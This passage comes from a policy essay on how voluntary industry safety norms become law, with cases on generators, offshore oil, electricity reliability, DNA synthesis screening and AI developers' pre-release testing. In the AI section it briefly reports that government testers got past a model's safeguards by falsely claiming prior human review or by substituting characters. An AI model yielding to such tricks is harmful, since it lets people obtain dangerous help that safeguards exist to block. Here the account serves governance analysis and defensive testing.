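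Epstein also objects to the general principle. The owners of the tugs and barges had a contract, so both had reasons to care about the cost of radios and the danger of storms. He argues that customs between contracting parties reflect what those parties want, and that courts should normally follow them. But he does not extend this to accidents between strangers, because companies that set a custom have no similar reason to consider people they don't bargain with.

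Epstein's factual criticism is strong, but Hand's principle is still useful for many safety norms. If an exploding machine injures a passer-by, neither Hand nor Epstein would let the manufacturer escape liability merely because its rivals skipped the same test. Cooter's approach leads to the same result, because the passer-by had no influence on the norm.

In 1972 a federal court in Ohio read the 1932 decision narrowly, in a passage quoted in vLex's entry for the case. It understood the decision to override an industry's custom only when later technological developments make that custom negligent. Even on this reading, a new and cheap safety test could oblige companies to change their practices. But a judge who hears a case after an accident knows which danger caused it, and may underestimate how many other precautions seemed equally sensible beforehand.

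### When a US agency must rely on a voluntary standard

The Consumer Product Safety Act gives American regulators a more explicit test. Since 1981, it has required the Consumer Product Safety Commission to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing a binding one if compliance with the voluntary standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk of injury and substantial compliance is likely.

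The effect of a voluntary standard depends on how well it prevents injuries and how many products meet it. If a standard prevents 90% of injuries from products that meet it, and 80% of products do, it prevents about 72% of all injuries, assuming the products would otherwise be equally dangerous. A stricter standard that prevents 99% of injuries from products that meet it prevents only about 20% of all injuries if 20% of products meet it.

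The Commission generally counts complying products, not complying companies. In the opening example, compliance may well be substantial if the five companies that test make 95% of the machines, but probably isn't if the other three make half of them. The Act doesn't set a percentage, and the seriousness of the injury matters too. In 1999 the Commission adopted a binding standard for bunk beds, in which young children had become trapped and died, although the great majority of beds already met the voluntary standard.

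A voluntary standard must meet both conditions for the Commission to defer to it, but failing them doesn't by itself justify a new rule. Companies may be ignoring the standard because it is a bad one. Before issuing a rule, the Commission must also find that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs and that it is the least burdensome way to reduce the risk adequately.

Widespread compliance suggests that a norm is workable, but it also means a law would add less. The case for enforcement is usually strongest when a norm works well and a significant minority of products still don't meet it. Even with high compliance, a law may be worthwhile if companies are likely to stop complying.

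### Two standards for portable generators

Portable generators, which people often use during power cuts, are a difficult case for this test. Their engines produce carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas with no smell. The Commission counted at least 1,332 deaths from generator carbon monoxide in the United States between 2004 and 2021, or about 74 a year. Many victims had run a generator in a house, basement or garage. Warning labels became compulsory in 2007, but the deaths continued.

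In November 2016 the Commission proposed binding limits on how much carbon monoxide a generator could emit. Two voluntary standards followed in 2018. The Portable Generator Manufacturers' Association wrote one, known as G300, and UL, a safety testing and standards organisation, wrote the other, UL 2201.

| | G300 | UL 2201 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on carbon monoxide emissions | None | 150 grams an hour |
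| Level near the generator that shuts it off | 800 parts per million, or an average of 400 over ten minutes | 400 parts per million, or an average of 150 over ten minutes |
| Share of deaths prevented in the Commission staff's simulations | About 87% | Nearly all |
| Use by manufacturers | More common | Rare |

Both standards require a sensor that turns the generator off when carbon monoxide builds up around it. The shut-off works well in a closed garage, but it can fail if the generator is just outside an open window or door, because the gas may collect in the house while the air around the sensor stays relatively clean. An emission limit still helps in that case because less gas enters the house.

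In 2022, the Commission's staff compared the standards by simulating how gas would have spread in incidents that killed 511 people. In the simulations, about one in eight of those people would still have died if the generators had met G300. The manufacturers' association estimated that its standard would have a considerably larger effect. Staff also found that neither standard had substantial compliance at the time.

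In April 2023 the Commission proposed a binding rule close to UL 2201, which it considered adequate but did not expect manufacturers to follow voluntarily. It considered G300 inadequate even when generators complied with it. The Commission estimated that its rule would prevent more than 2,000 deaths over thirty years, with benefits several times the costs.

The word "adequately" makes this a dispute about values as well as engineering. If every generator met G300 and the simulations were representative, deaths would fall from about 74 a year to about 10. One could reasonably call that adequate, or argue that ten deaths a year are too many when a known design would prevent nearly all of them. The extra cost of that design also matters, but the phrase "adequately reduce the risk" doesn't specify how to weigh it.

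The number of deaths a standard prevents also depends on how many manufacturers follow it. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of new generators met G300 and 5% met UL 2201. G300 would prevent about 61% of the deaths from new generators, and UL 2201 about 5%. A law requiring UL 2201 could raise that 5% to 94% if 95% of generators complied. Part of the gain would come from the stricter standard, and part from reaching manufacturers that follow neither. A law requiring G300 would bring only the second gain, but it would cost less for companies that already meet G300.

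The Commission announced in December 2006 that it was considering a rule, but it had not adopted a final one by early 2025. In May 2025 President Trump removed the three Democrats among its five commissioners. The two remaining Republicans were generally more sceptical of new binding rules, which made a final rule less likely.

This history suggests that the statutory test can encourage useful voluntary standards but also delay regulation. The prospect of regulation probably encouraged manufacturers to write G300, which put automatic shut-offs on many generators without a final rule. But the agency has to evaluate each new voluntary standard before it can act, so an industry could stall by repeatedly offering standards that are almost good enough.

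### Rules that cost rivals more

A norm that reduces harm can also appeal to its supporters because it puts their competitors at a disadvantage. Salop and Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its competitors' costs more. Competitors then have to charge more or sell less, which lets the company raise its own prices or win their customers.

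Suppose a safety test costs a company $4 million a year, no matter how many machines it sells. A large company that sells 40,000 machines pays $100 per machine, and a small one that sells 4,000 pays $1,000. If a law requires the test and the market price rises by $300 because small companies charge more or close, the large company gains $200 per machine, or $8 million a year, so it would support the law even if the test were useless. If it already ran the test voluntarily, it would gain the full $300 per machine because its costs wouldn't rise.

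Small American toy companies had reason to worry that a safety law would burden them more than their large competitors. Mattel, one of the largest toy makers, recalled millions of toys in 2007, some of them because of lead paint. The next year Congress required independent testing of children's products. Makers of handmade toys complained that the tests could cost more than they earned from a product. Mattel, however, obtained approval in 2009 to use its own laboratories, under rules meant to protect the laboratories from company pressure. Congress gave the smallest manufacturers some relief in 2011. Testing toys for lead may still have been wise, but Mattel, whose failures helped bring about the law, could absorb its costs more easily than many companies that had done nothing wrong.

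A holdout can also have a legitimate complaint about who owns the safer technology. Stephen Gass, an American inventor, developed a table saw that stops its blade within milliseconds of touching skin. Major saw manufacturers didn't adopt it, so he and his partners founded SawStop to sell it. In 2003 they asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to require such protection. The rule could have prevented thousands of serious injuries, but it could also have forced competitors to buy licences from the people who proposed it. One remedy is to make the patent holder offer licences on reasonable terms before the rule takes effect.

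Someone who profits from a rule may still be right about it. A more informative test is whether the rule's supporters would accept a version that gives them less of an advantage. A careful company has little safety reason to oppose a rule that specifies the result and lets competitors choose how to achieve it. By contrast, steel companies once packed a meeting to keep plastic conduit, a competing product, out of the electrical code. A government can also reduce large companies' advantage by paying for small companies' tests or letting several companies share a laboratory. Exempting small companies is riskier, because their machines can be as dangerous as those of large companies.

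The companies that oppose a law may have selfish motives too. The three holdouts will describe the test as a barrier to competition whether they can't afford it or don't want to pay. A legislator can check which is true by comparing the cost of the test with each holdout's sales and asking whether new companies have managed to comply.

### Questions to ask about a norm

Together, these tests suggest five questions. A legislator should be especially cautious if the answer to the first is no, because no answer to the other four can justify forcing companies to run a useless test.

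- Does the norm work? Evidence that products which meet it cause less harm, after allowing for other differences between companies, is worth more than a count of the companies that follow it. For rare accidents, simulations like those for generators may be the best evidence available.
- Who bears the harm? If it falls on people who chose the product and understood the danger, the norm may already reflect what they want. If it falls on strangers, companies have too little reason to protect them, and the norm may need to be stricter before it becomes law.
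- Why do the holdouts hold out? They may be free-riding, waiting for others to move, unable to afford the test, or using a different method that works as well. Only free-riding clearly calls for a lasting penalty.
- Can an outsider verify a breach? An inspector can measure a generator's emissions, but may find it much harder to judge whether a company tested an AI model thoroughly. If nobody can verify the important part, companies may satisfy the letter of the law and neglect the rest.
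- Whom does the rule favour? If it mainly helps the companies that wrote it, legislators should look for another version that would prevent as much harm with less damage to competition.

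## Legal routes from voluntary norm to binding rule

A legislator who decides that all eight companies must run the safety test still has to choose how to require it by law. She could write the procedure into a statute, but few legislators know enough to write it well, and statutes are slow to change. Most legal routes therefore leave some of the drafting to private bodies. The table compares five routes.

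| Route | Who writes the rule | Who updates it | Who must comply | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing companies' own promises | Each company | The company, whenever it likes | Companies that made a promise | Usually an order the first time, and fines for breaking the order |
| Incorporation by reference (a regulation names a private standard) | A private standards body | The agency, by adopting a new edition | Every company the regulation covers | The regulation's usual penalties |
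| Safe harbour (following a standard counts as obeying the law) | The legislature writes a general duty, a private or public body the detailed standard | The body that wrote the standard, often with official approval | Every company owes the duty, but none has to use the standard | Loss of the legal protection |
| Supervised self-regulation | An industry body, with a public agency's approval | The industry body, sometimes on the agency's orders | Every company the statute covers | Fines from the industry body, which the agency can review |
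| Licensed private verifiers | Government sets the goals, verifiers write the details | Each verifier | Every company that must hire a verifier | Loss of the verifier's approval |

### Holding companies to their promises

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices in the United States. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect what they buy. The Commission normally presumes that express claims are material. So a manufacturer that advertises "we test every design" and then skips the test breaks the law, even if no law requires the test.

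The Commission has policed online privacy this way. Many companies published privacy policies that no general federal law required, and the Commission took action against some that broke them. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had shared information after telling users they could keep it private. It paid no fine but accepted an order restricting its conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated that order. Companies usually pay much less for a first broken promise than for a second, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away the Commission's main way of recovering money for a first one.

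This route needs no new standard, so a government can use it at once. But a company can avoid it by promising nothing, or by saying only that it "aims" to test. The three companies that skip the test can't be penalized this way unless they claim to run it, and the other five can openly withdraw their promises, as Google did with its pledge on weapons. Strict enforcement might lead companies to promise less. A legislature can prevent that by requiring every company to publish a safety policy and follow it, as California's AI law does for large developers. Companies would still decide much of what goes into their policies.

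### Naming a private standard in a regulation

Incorporation by reference makes a private standard binding by naming it in a law or regulation, as Ohio did with the boiler code. This gives regulators a text that engineers already know.

A regulation that adopts an industry standard can name a fixed edition or whichever edition is the latest. US federal regulations name a fixed edition because the government's rules on incorporation exclude later revisions until the agency adopts them. Officials can then read the whole text before it becomes law, but the law stays the same when engineers improve the standard. Naming the latest edition keeps the law current, but it lets a private committee change the law without any public body agreeing, so a packed meeting like the steel companies' could change everyone's legal duties. Some state courts have held that this unlawfully hands over legislative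 power.

People also dispute whether a standards body can charge for a text that has become law. Critics say everyone must be able to read the law for free, including the workers and neighbours a safety rule protects. Standards bodies reply that sales pay for the committees' work. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit group, could post standards that had been incorporated into law online without permission, partly because the publishers had little evidence that years of free posting had hurt their sales. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice decided that the public interest required the European Commission to release several toy safety standards the group had requested.

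Neither ruling removes the risk that free access will give corporate members more influence over the text of standards. If sales did fall, standards bodies would depend more on those members' fees.

### Offshore oil, where a voluntary practice lost ground

The offshore oil industry shows how incorporation by reference works. According to the Transportation Research Board, a 1990 report led the federal offshore regulator, then called the Minerals Management Service, to press the industry for a safety practice of its own. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, responded with Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75). It describes a management system in which the operator analyses hazards, controls changes to equipment, trains workers, investigates incidents and audits the results. The regulator encouraged operators to adopt such a system but did not require it.

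In 1998, operators that accounted for 98% of offshore production in federal waters reported having a safety management system. By 2006 the figure was about 60%, according to BOEMRE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), the final rule that made the practice compulsory. In 2009, 54% of operators had a system, and some of those had adopted only parts of RP 75.

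The last figure counts operators and the first two count production, so they don't form a single trend. Even the fall from 98% to 60% is puzzling, because BOEMRE also said that every operator with a high level of activity had a system in 2010. The surveys may have asked different questions. The figures still support the agency's main point that many operators had no system after nearly twenty years of encouragement.

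The regulator asked for comments on a possible mandate in 2006, and in June 2009 it proposed to require four of RP 75's twelve elements. Most commenters wanted the practice to stay voluntary. They said that the industry's safety record was excellent and that a mandate would add paperwork without preventing accidents. Some suggested requiring a system only from operators with poor records, but the regulator replied that it wanted to prevent accidents at other operators too.

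On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill. That October, the agency, by then renamed BOEMRE, issued its final rule requiring operators to follow all of RP 75, not just the four elements. They had until November 2011 to comply.

The disaster probably made the stronger rule politically possible, but it wasn't good evidence for the rule. Investigators had not yet established the cause. BP, which was drilling the well, was one of the largest producers in the Gulf of Mexico, so if BOEMRE was right that high-activity operators already had safety management systems, BP had one too. The agency's better evidence was its analysis of incidents from 2000 to 2009, most of which it attributed to human factors rather than equipment failure. Many commenters disputed that this analysis supported the rule.

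The burden fell mainly on smaller companies. BOEMRE estimated that a low-activity operator with no system would pay $147,000 to set one up and $80,000 a year to maintain it. A high-activity operator already had a system, so it would pay only to maintain it, at about $1.7 million a year. An operator that breaks the rule may receive a citation, or a civil penalty if the violation threatens people or the environment. In serious cases the agency can bar it from operating offshore.

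The agency based its 2010 rule on the industry's text and let an operator's own qualified staff audit its system. A second rule in 2013 went beyond that text by requiring independent auditors and giving workers on site more say over safety, as the *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) Fact Sheet* explains.

It is hard to say how many accidents the mandate has prevented. BSEE, the bureau that now regulates offshore safety, has published an analysis of the fourth round of audits, but audits mainly show whether operators have working systems. A comparison of accidents before and after 2010 would also reflect a months-long halt to deepwater drilling and new rules on well design.

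### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects companies that follow a named standard, without forcing anyone to use it. The European Union has used this approach for many products since the 1980s. Legislation sets essential requirements, for example that a machine must not expose its operator to moving parts. Private standards bodies then write detailed standards, and the European Commission publishes references to those it accepts. A product that meets an accepted standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat it as legal unless someone shows that it isn't. The EU's AI Act takes the same approach.

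An optional standard suits a company that uses a different but equally good test, since the company can use that test to show that its machine meets the essential requirements. In practice, proving this can be expensive, so small companies often follow the standard anyway.

Some safe harbours only reduce the cost of lawsuits. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework gains a defence if customers sue it over a data breach. The defence is worth only as much as the lawsuits it prevents, which may be too little to persuade a holdout to adopt a framework. If the standard is weak, the defence can also protect companies that knew they should have done more.

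### Electricity, where the industry asked for a law

Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body writes and enforces the rules, and a public agency can reject them or review the body's penalties. American electricity companies have worked this way since 2007, after decades of voluntary rules.

Electric companies' grids are connected, so a mistake at one company can black out its neighbours. After a blackout across the Northeast in 1965, the companies formed a council in 1968 to write common reliability criteria. It later became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) describes a system that relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. Nearly all the large companies took part, but participation is weak evidence of how well they followed the criteria.

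The voluntary system came under strain when governments opened electricity markets to competition in the 1990s. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (Macey, Welton and Wiseman, 2024) explains that a regulated monopoly could recover the cost of reliability from its customers, plus a generous return, but a company facing competitors had no such guarantee.

Industry leaders saw the need for binding rules before the next disaster. In 1997 a panel that NERC set up recommended mandatory standards, and an Energy Department task force reached a similar conclusion. NERC's board approved the text of a proposed law in February 1999, with support from a broad coalition of industry groups. Members of Congress put the text into several bills, but none passed, partly because of disagreements over how to divide authority between the states and the federal government.

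On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that companies' violations of NERC's voluntary standards had contributed directly to the blackout. Power lines had touched overgrown trees, and operators had lacked the tools and training to respond. In 2005 Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which contained the industry's text almost word for word.

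Under the Act, NERC writes reliability standards and sends them to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC can approve a standard or send it back, but cannot rewrite it. FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, except when judging how a standard affects competition. This exception is a sensible guard against capture, because the industry's own interests are most likely to distort its judgement about competition.

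NERC had made its rules easier to enforce before the Act passed. It turned its guides into 90 measurable standards, which took effect on a voluntary basis in April 2005, according to NERC. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007) approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had proposed by then. From June 2007, a violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. ElectricNet (2007) quoted NERC's president, Rick Sergel, as saying that voluntary guidelines had worked very well "to a point, but they were not enough".

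Enforcement was cumbersome at first because even minor violations required extensive paperwork. NERC gradually adopted simpler procedures for low-risk cases, but an industry body can lighten its own enforcement only as far as the public agency allows. FERC accepted many of the simpler procedures, but in 2017 it refused to let NERC stop publishing minor violations that companies had recorded themselves. In 2022 it rejected a plan to drop the minimum audit frequency for the main grid operators.

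### Did mandatory standards make the grid more reliable?

The best evidence for the mandate concerns trees. Companies must now keep them away from major power lines. ReliabilityFirst's *Enforcement Explained* reports that, since 2020, violations of this standard have had the highest average penalty of any NERC standard outside the group that protects critical infrastructure. Trees have still caused outages, the worst of which cut off about 40,000 customers in 2007, but none has set off a cascade like the one in 2003. First and Faugust, both lawyers at FERC, leave open whether this is due to the standards or to luck.

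Luck could well explain why no blackout on the scale of 2003 has happened since. The most notorious blackouts, in 1965, 1977 and 2003, came 19 years apart on average. If such events struck at random at that rate, there would be about a 35% chance of none in the 20 years after 2003, even without a new law. Large outages from other causes have continued. Human error led to blackouts in Florida in 2008 and in the Southwest in 2011, and in both cases operators knew too little about the state of the system, as in 2003. Florida Power & Light paid $25 million to settle the 2008 case.

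*Restoring Faith in the Bulk-Power System* (McAllister and Dawson, 2010) noted that no outage like those of 1965, 1977 or 2003 had occurred where a company was in full compliance with the standards. This is weak evidence that compliance prevents blackouts, because investigators who search a company's records after a blackout are likely to find some violation. The energy lawyer Steve Huntoon concluded instead that mandatory standards have had little measurable effect and that standards could prevent relatively few outages.

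Two winter storms offer another comparison. In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri caused a blackout in Texas and nearby states. Macey and colleagues cite a state estimate of at least 210 deaths from the storm, and press reports that Texas grid operators had ignored recommendations NERC made after an earlier cold spell. NERC later introduced binding cold-weather standards. When another severe storm, Fern, struck in January 2026, operators didn't have to cut off any customers to protect the grid, and far fewer power plants failed than during Uri. *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026) credits years of winter preparation, but Robb runs NERC, and he acknowledges that the storm was milder than forecasters first expected and that closed schools and businesses reduced demand.

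None of this isolates the effect of legal force. It is clearer that the mandate reached companies that peer pressure had not, and gave them a financial reason to trim their trees.

### Licensed private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield thinks governments are often too slow to write rules for a fast-moving economy. In *Law for a Flat World* (2010), she argues that markets are better than lawmakers at finding cheap solutions to complicated and changing problems, but that they need an appropriate structure to serve public goals. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed such a structure in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

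Under this proposal, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can show they would achieve it. Each company must hire one of these regulators. The regulators write detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to achieve the outcome at the lowest cost. The government checks their results and can revoke their licences. In the opening example, the three holdouts couldn't avoid testing altogether, but they could choose a regulator with a cheaper test.

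Companies that choose their own auditors might also choose ones who ask few questions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

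Assigning auditors at random removes the company's choice, which conflicts with Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, where private regulators compete for clients. The government would have to rely more on rechecking the regulators' work and threatening to revoke their licences. That is feasible for smoke, which an inspector can measure on any day, but much harder for rare disasters, because a lax regulator's clients may go for years without an accident. The government would then have to judge the quality of each regulator's tests, which would require much of the expertise that the system was supposed to supply.

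### DNA screening, still mostly voluntary

Biologists can order DNA from companies that make it to a sequence the customer sends. Someone could use such a service to obtain parts of a dangerous virus. Many sellers therefore screen orders by comparing the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and by checking that the customer has a legitimate use for it.

In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to follow a common screening protocol. The consortium has long estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, excluding laboratories that make DNA with their own machines. Some sellers outside the consortium also screen, but others don't. Screening takes expert staff time, so a seller that skips it can charge less and deliver sooner.

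An 80% share protects the public less here than it would for an ordinary product. If 80% of portable generators shut off safely, roughly 80% of buyers benefit, because most buyers don't seek out a dangerous one. But a person who wants to make a weapon will look for a seller that doesn't screen.

Screening can also fail. Edison, Toner and Esvelt, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in 2024 that, with the FBI's knowledge, they had placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 sellers, and 36 of them shipped the fragments. A law that required sellers to screen, without testing how well they did it, might therefore achieve little.

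US policy has relied on voluntary guidance and conditions on federal funding. The Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and expanded it in 2023. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy from sellers that screen. Sellers would have had a strong reason to screen but no legal duty to do so, and privately funded buyers could still have bought from sellers that didn't.

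The framework was due to apply from late April 2025, but it rested on an executive order that President Trump had revoked in January. On May 5 he ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days and to propose a way to cover research that receives no federal funding. The deadline passed without a new framework. In July the administration's AI Action Plan again called for federally funded institutions to use only sellers that screen. A president can quickly introduce a purchasing condition or withdraw a predecessor's.

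Legislation would be harder to reverse. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, introduced in 2023, would have required sellers to screen, but expired without a vote in either chamber. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to write binding screening rules. The European Commission included screening duties in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025.

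No DNA screening mandate has been in force long enough for anyone to measure its effect. DNA screening also hasn't had a disaster like the 2003 blackout or Deepwater Horizon. In both of those industries, someone had already drafted a mandate before the disaster, which made it possible to act within months or a couple of years. Supporters of screening laws want to act before there are victims, but they have to persuade legislators with estimates and tests instead of an accident report.

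### When the rule outlives the practice

A voluntary norm can change as soon as engineers find a better method. Once it becomes law, companies may have to keep following a practice that the industry has abandoned or improved. This can waste money and leave new dangers unaddressed.

The offshore rule named the third edition of RP 75, from 2004. API (2019) announced a new edition, which it said reflected state-of-the-art systems. A new edition has no legal force until the regulator amends its rule, and until then a company that prefers the new text must also satisfy the old one.

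Electricity standards became outdated in a different way. NERC designed many of them for large power plants that run steadily on fossil or nuclear fuel. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries connect to the grid through electronic devices called inverters, and groups of these installations sometimes shut down together after a fault. Many were individually too small for NERC's standards to cover. Macey and colleagues argue that NERC was slow to adapt because its structure favours established companies, and they recommend more direct public oversight.

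FERC had the power to respond, and in 2022 it ordered NERC to bring these inverter-based sources under its standards. By 2024 it had approved new criteria that lowered the main size threshold from 75 to 20 megavolt-amperes, a measure of generating capacity. NERC expected the criteria to cover about 97.5% of the inverter-based capacity on the main grid. Supervised self-regulation can thus remedy the freezing of rules, but here it took about two years just to settle who had to comply.

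A law that sets a fixed technical threshold can become outdated especially quickly in AI. A California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, on the assumption that more training makes a model more capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that OpenAI released o1-mini that same month. The model was small and almost certainly below the threshold, but it outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding because it spent more time on each question. They suggest applying the law to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research, instead of to models above a training threshold. Spending is also an imperfect proxy, but it doesn't depend on how a company trains its models.

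DNA screening has a similar problem because it depends on lists of known dangers. Wittmann and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) used AI tools to redesign toxins on a computer and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. Updated software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work as toxins. A law that specified the older software, or even its method of comparison, would have protected sellers who didn't update.

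The remedies depend on the route:

- With incorporation by reference, the legislature can require the agency to decide on each new edition within a fixed time, such as a year. The agency can also accept a different method if a company shows that it is at least as safe.
- A safe harbour can expire unless companies keep up. Ohio's cybersecurity law gives a company one year to conform after the body responsible for its chosen framework revises it.
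- Under supervised self-regulation, the agency can order the industry body to write a new standard and set a deadline.
- Private verifiers can change their methods without waiting for the government, as long as the government's goals still make sense.

Companies can update their own safety policies quickly, but they can weaken them just as quickly. Other ways of keeping standards current carry some of the same risk, because a committee that can quickly add a useful test can also quickly remove an expensive one. Government could let companies adopt stricter provisions immediately but require public approval for any change that lowers protection. This works when a revision only changes a number, such as the distance between a tree and a power line. But when a revision replaces one test with another, someone with technical knowledge has to judge which is better, and the agency needs its own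 experts to avoid leaving that judgement to the companies.

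## What AI developers test before release, and which do not

By December 2026 most leading American AI developers had promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, and several also let the US government test them. Fewer developers in Europe and China had made detailed promises. The promises also vary in what they require. A company can truthfully say it tests a model whether it spends weeks trying to draw out the model's most dangerous capabilities or only runs a few standard sets of questions.

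### The first promises, in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The first commitment was to have both staff and outsiders red-team models, which means probing them for weaknesses. The testers were to look for hacking ability, help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and several other dangers. Other commitments included sharing information about risks, reporting publicly on safety, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

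The July version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that trailed the leaders could release a new model that the commitments didn't cover. When the second group of companies signed, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best one. The White House set up no way to check whether companies followed the commitments.

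At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. This group was more international, including Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set, but again there was no penalty for breaking the promise.

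### How companies kept the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used external red-teamers. It scores all 16 companies using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

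The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Nvidia scored 50% and Apple 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association.

Companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. Both groups were scored more than 15 months after signing, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. If so, the first group's high scores may partly reflect what those companies would have done anyway.

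The indicators closest to pre-deployment testing show a wider gap. Only OpenAI and Anthropic gave evidence of red-teaming that covered every risk area in the commitment, and only they shared non-public information with the government.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.

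A zero means a company published no adequate evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. The scoring was generous in other places. A company that made no image or audio models automatically passed the four indicators on labelling AI-generated content, which added about 13 percentage points to its total. The overall scores therefore show roughly how much companies disclosed, but are less reliable on how carefully they tested.

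### What the safety frameworks contain

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published safety framework in December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). That was 60% of the twenty companies that had made commitments linked to the Seoul summit. Mistral, Samsung, IBM and Zhipu were among those missing from the list. Some of the missing companies were no longer trying to build the most capable models, so the share was probably higher among those that still were.

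METR looked for nine elements in twelve frameworks. Six frameworks contained all nine: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. The element most often missing was a stated intention to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing, which only seven included. Without it, a low score is weak evidence of safety. The framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lacked this element and gave no timetable for evaluations and no conditions for halting development.

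Even frameworks with the same elements cover different dangers. Google DeepMind's framework covers weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, and models that work against their developers' intentions. Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Cohere, a Canadian developer, focuses mainly on problems such as malware and illegal discrimination.

The wording of a developer's safety policy also affects what it commits the developer to do. xAI describes procedures that it "may utilize". Meta bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which could let a dangerous model pass if a rival's model already offers the same help.

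METR's count covers what companies wrote in their frameworks, and a company can test more or less thoroughly than its framework requires. The count is also a year old, and at least one company, Anthropic, has substantially changed its framework since.

### Testing by the US government

OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to government testing in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Their agreements were with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI in 2025. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated those with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the administration's priorities. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that Microsoft reached a similar agreement with the UK's AI Security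 Institute.

The agreements let officials test models before the public can use them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings.

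This testing can improve a product without legal power behind it. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes earlier work in which CAISI got past Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses.

It is less clear what happens if a company doesn't want to fix a problem. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements or any controls it would impose after a bad result. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that CAISI also had no permanent legal standing in May 2026. White House officials had recently forced out its director after four days over his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

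The companies were under pressure when they signed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration might require clearance for new models. In March, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on military use. A developer might accept testing to avoid a stricter rule or to stay on good terms with the government, and Short and Toffel's study found that promises made under threat were less reliable than others.

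### Meta and the claim that every major developer takes part

Tom's Hardware wrote in May that every major US frontier lab now took part in government testing before release, and SecureWorld wrote the same. Both counted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and left out Meta.

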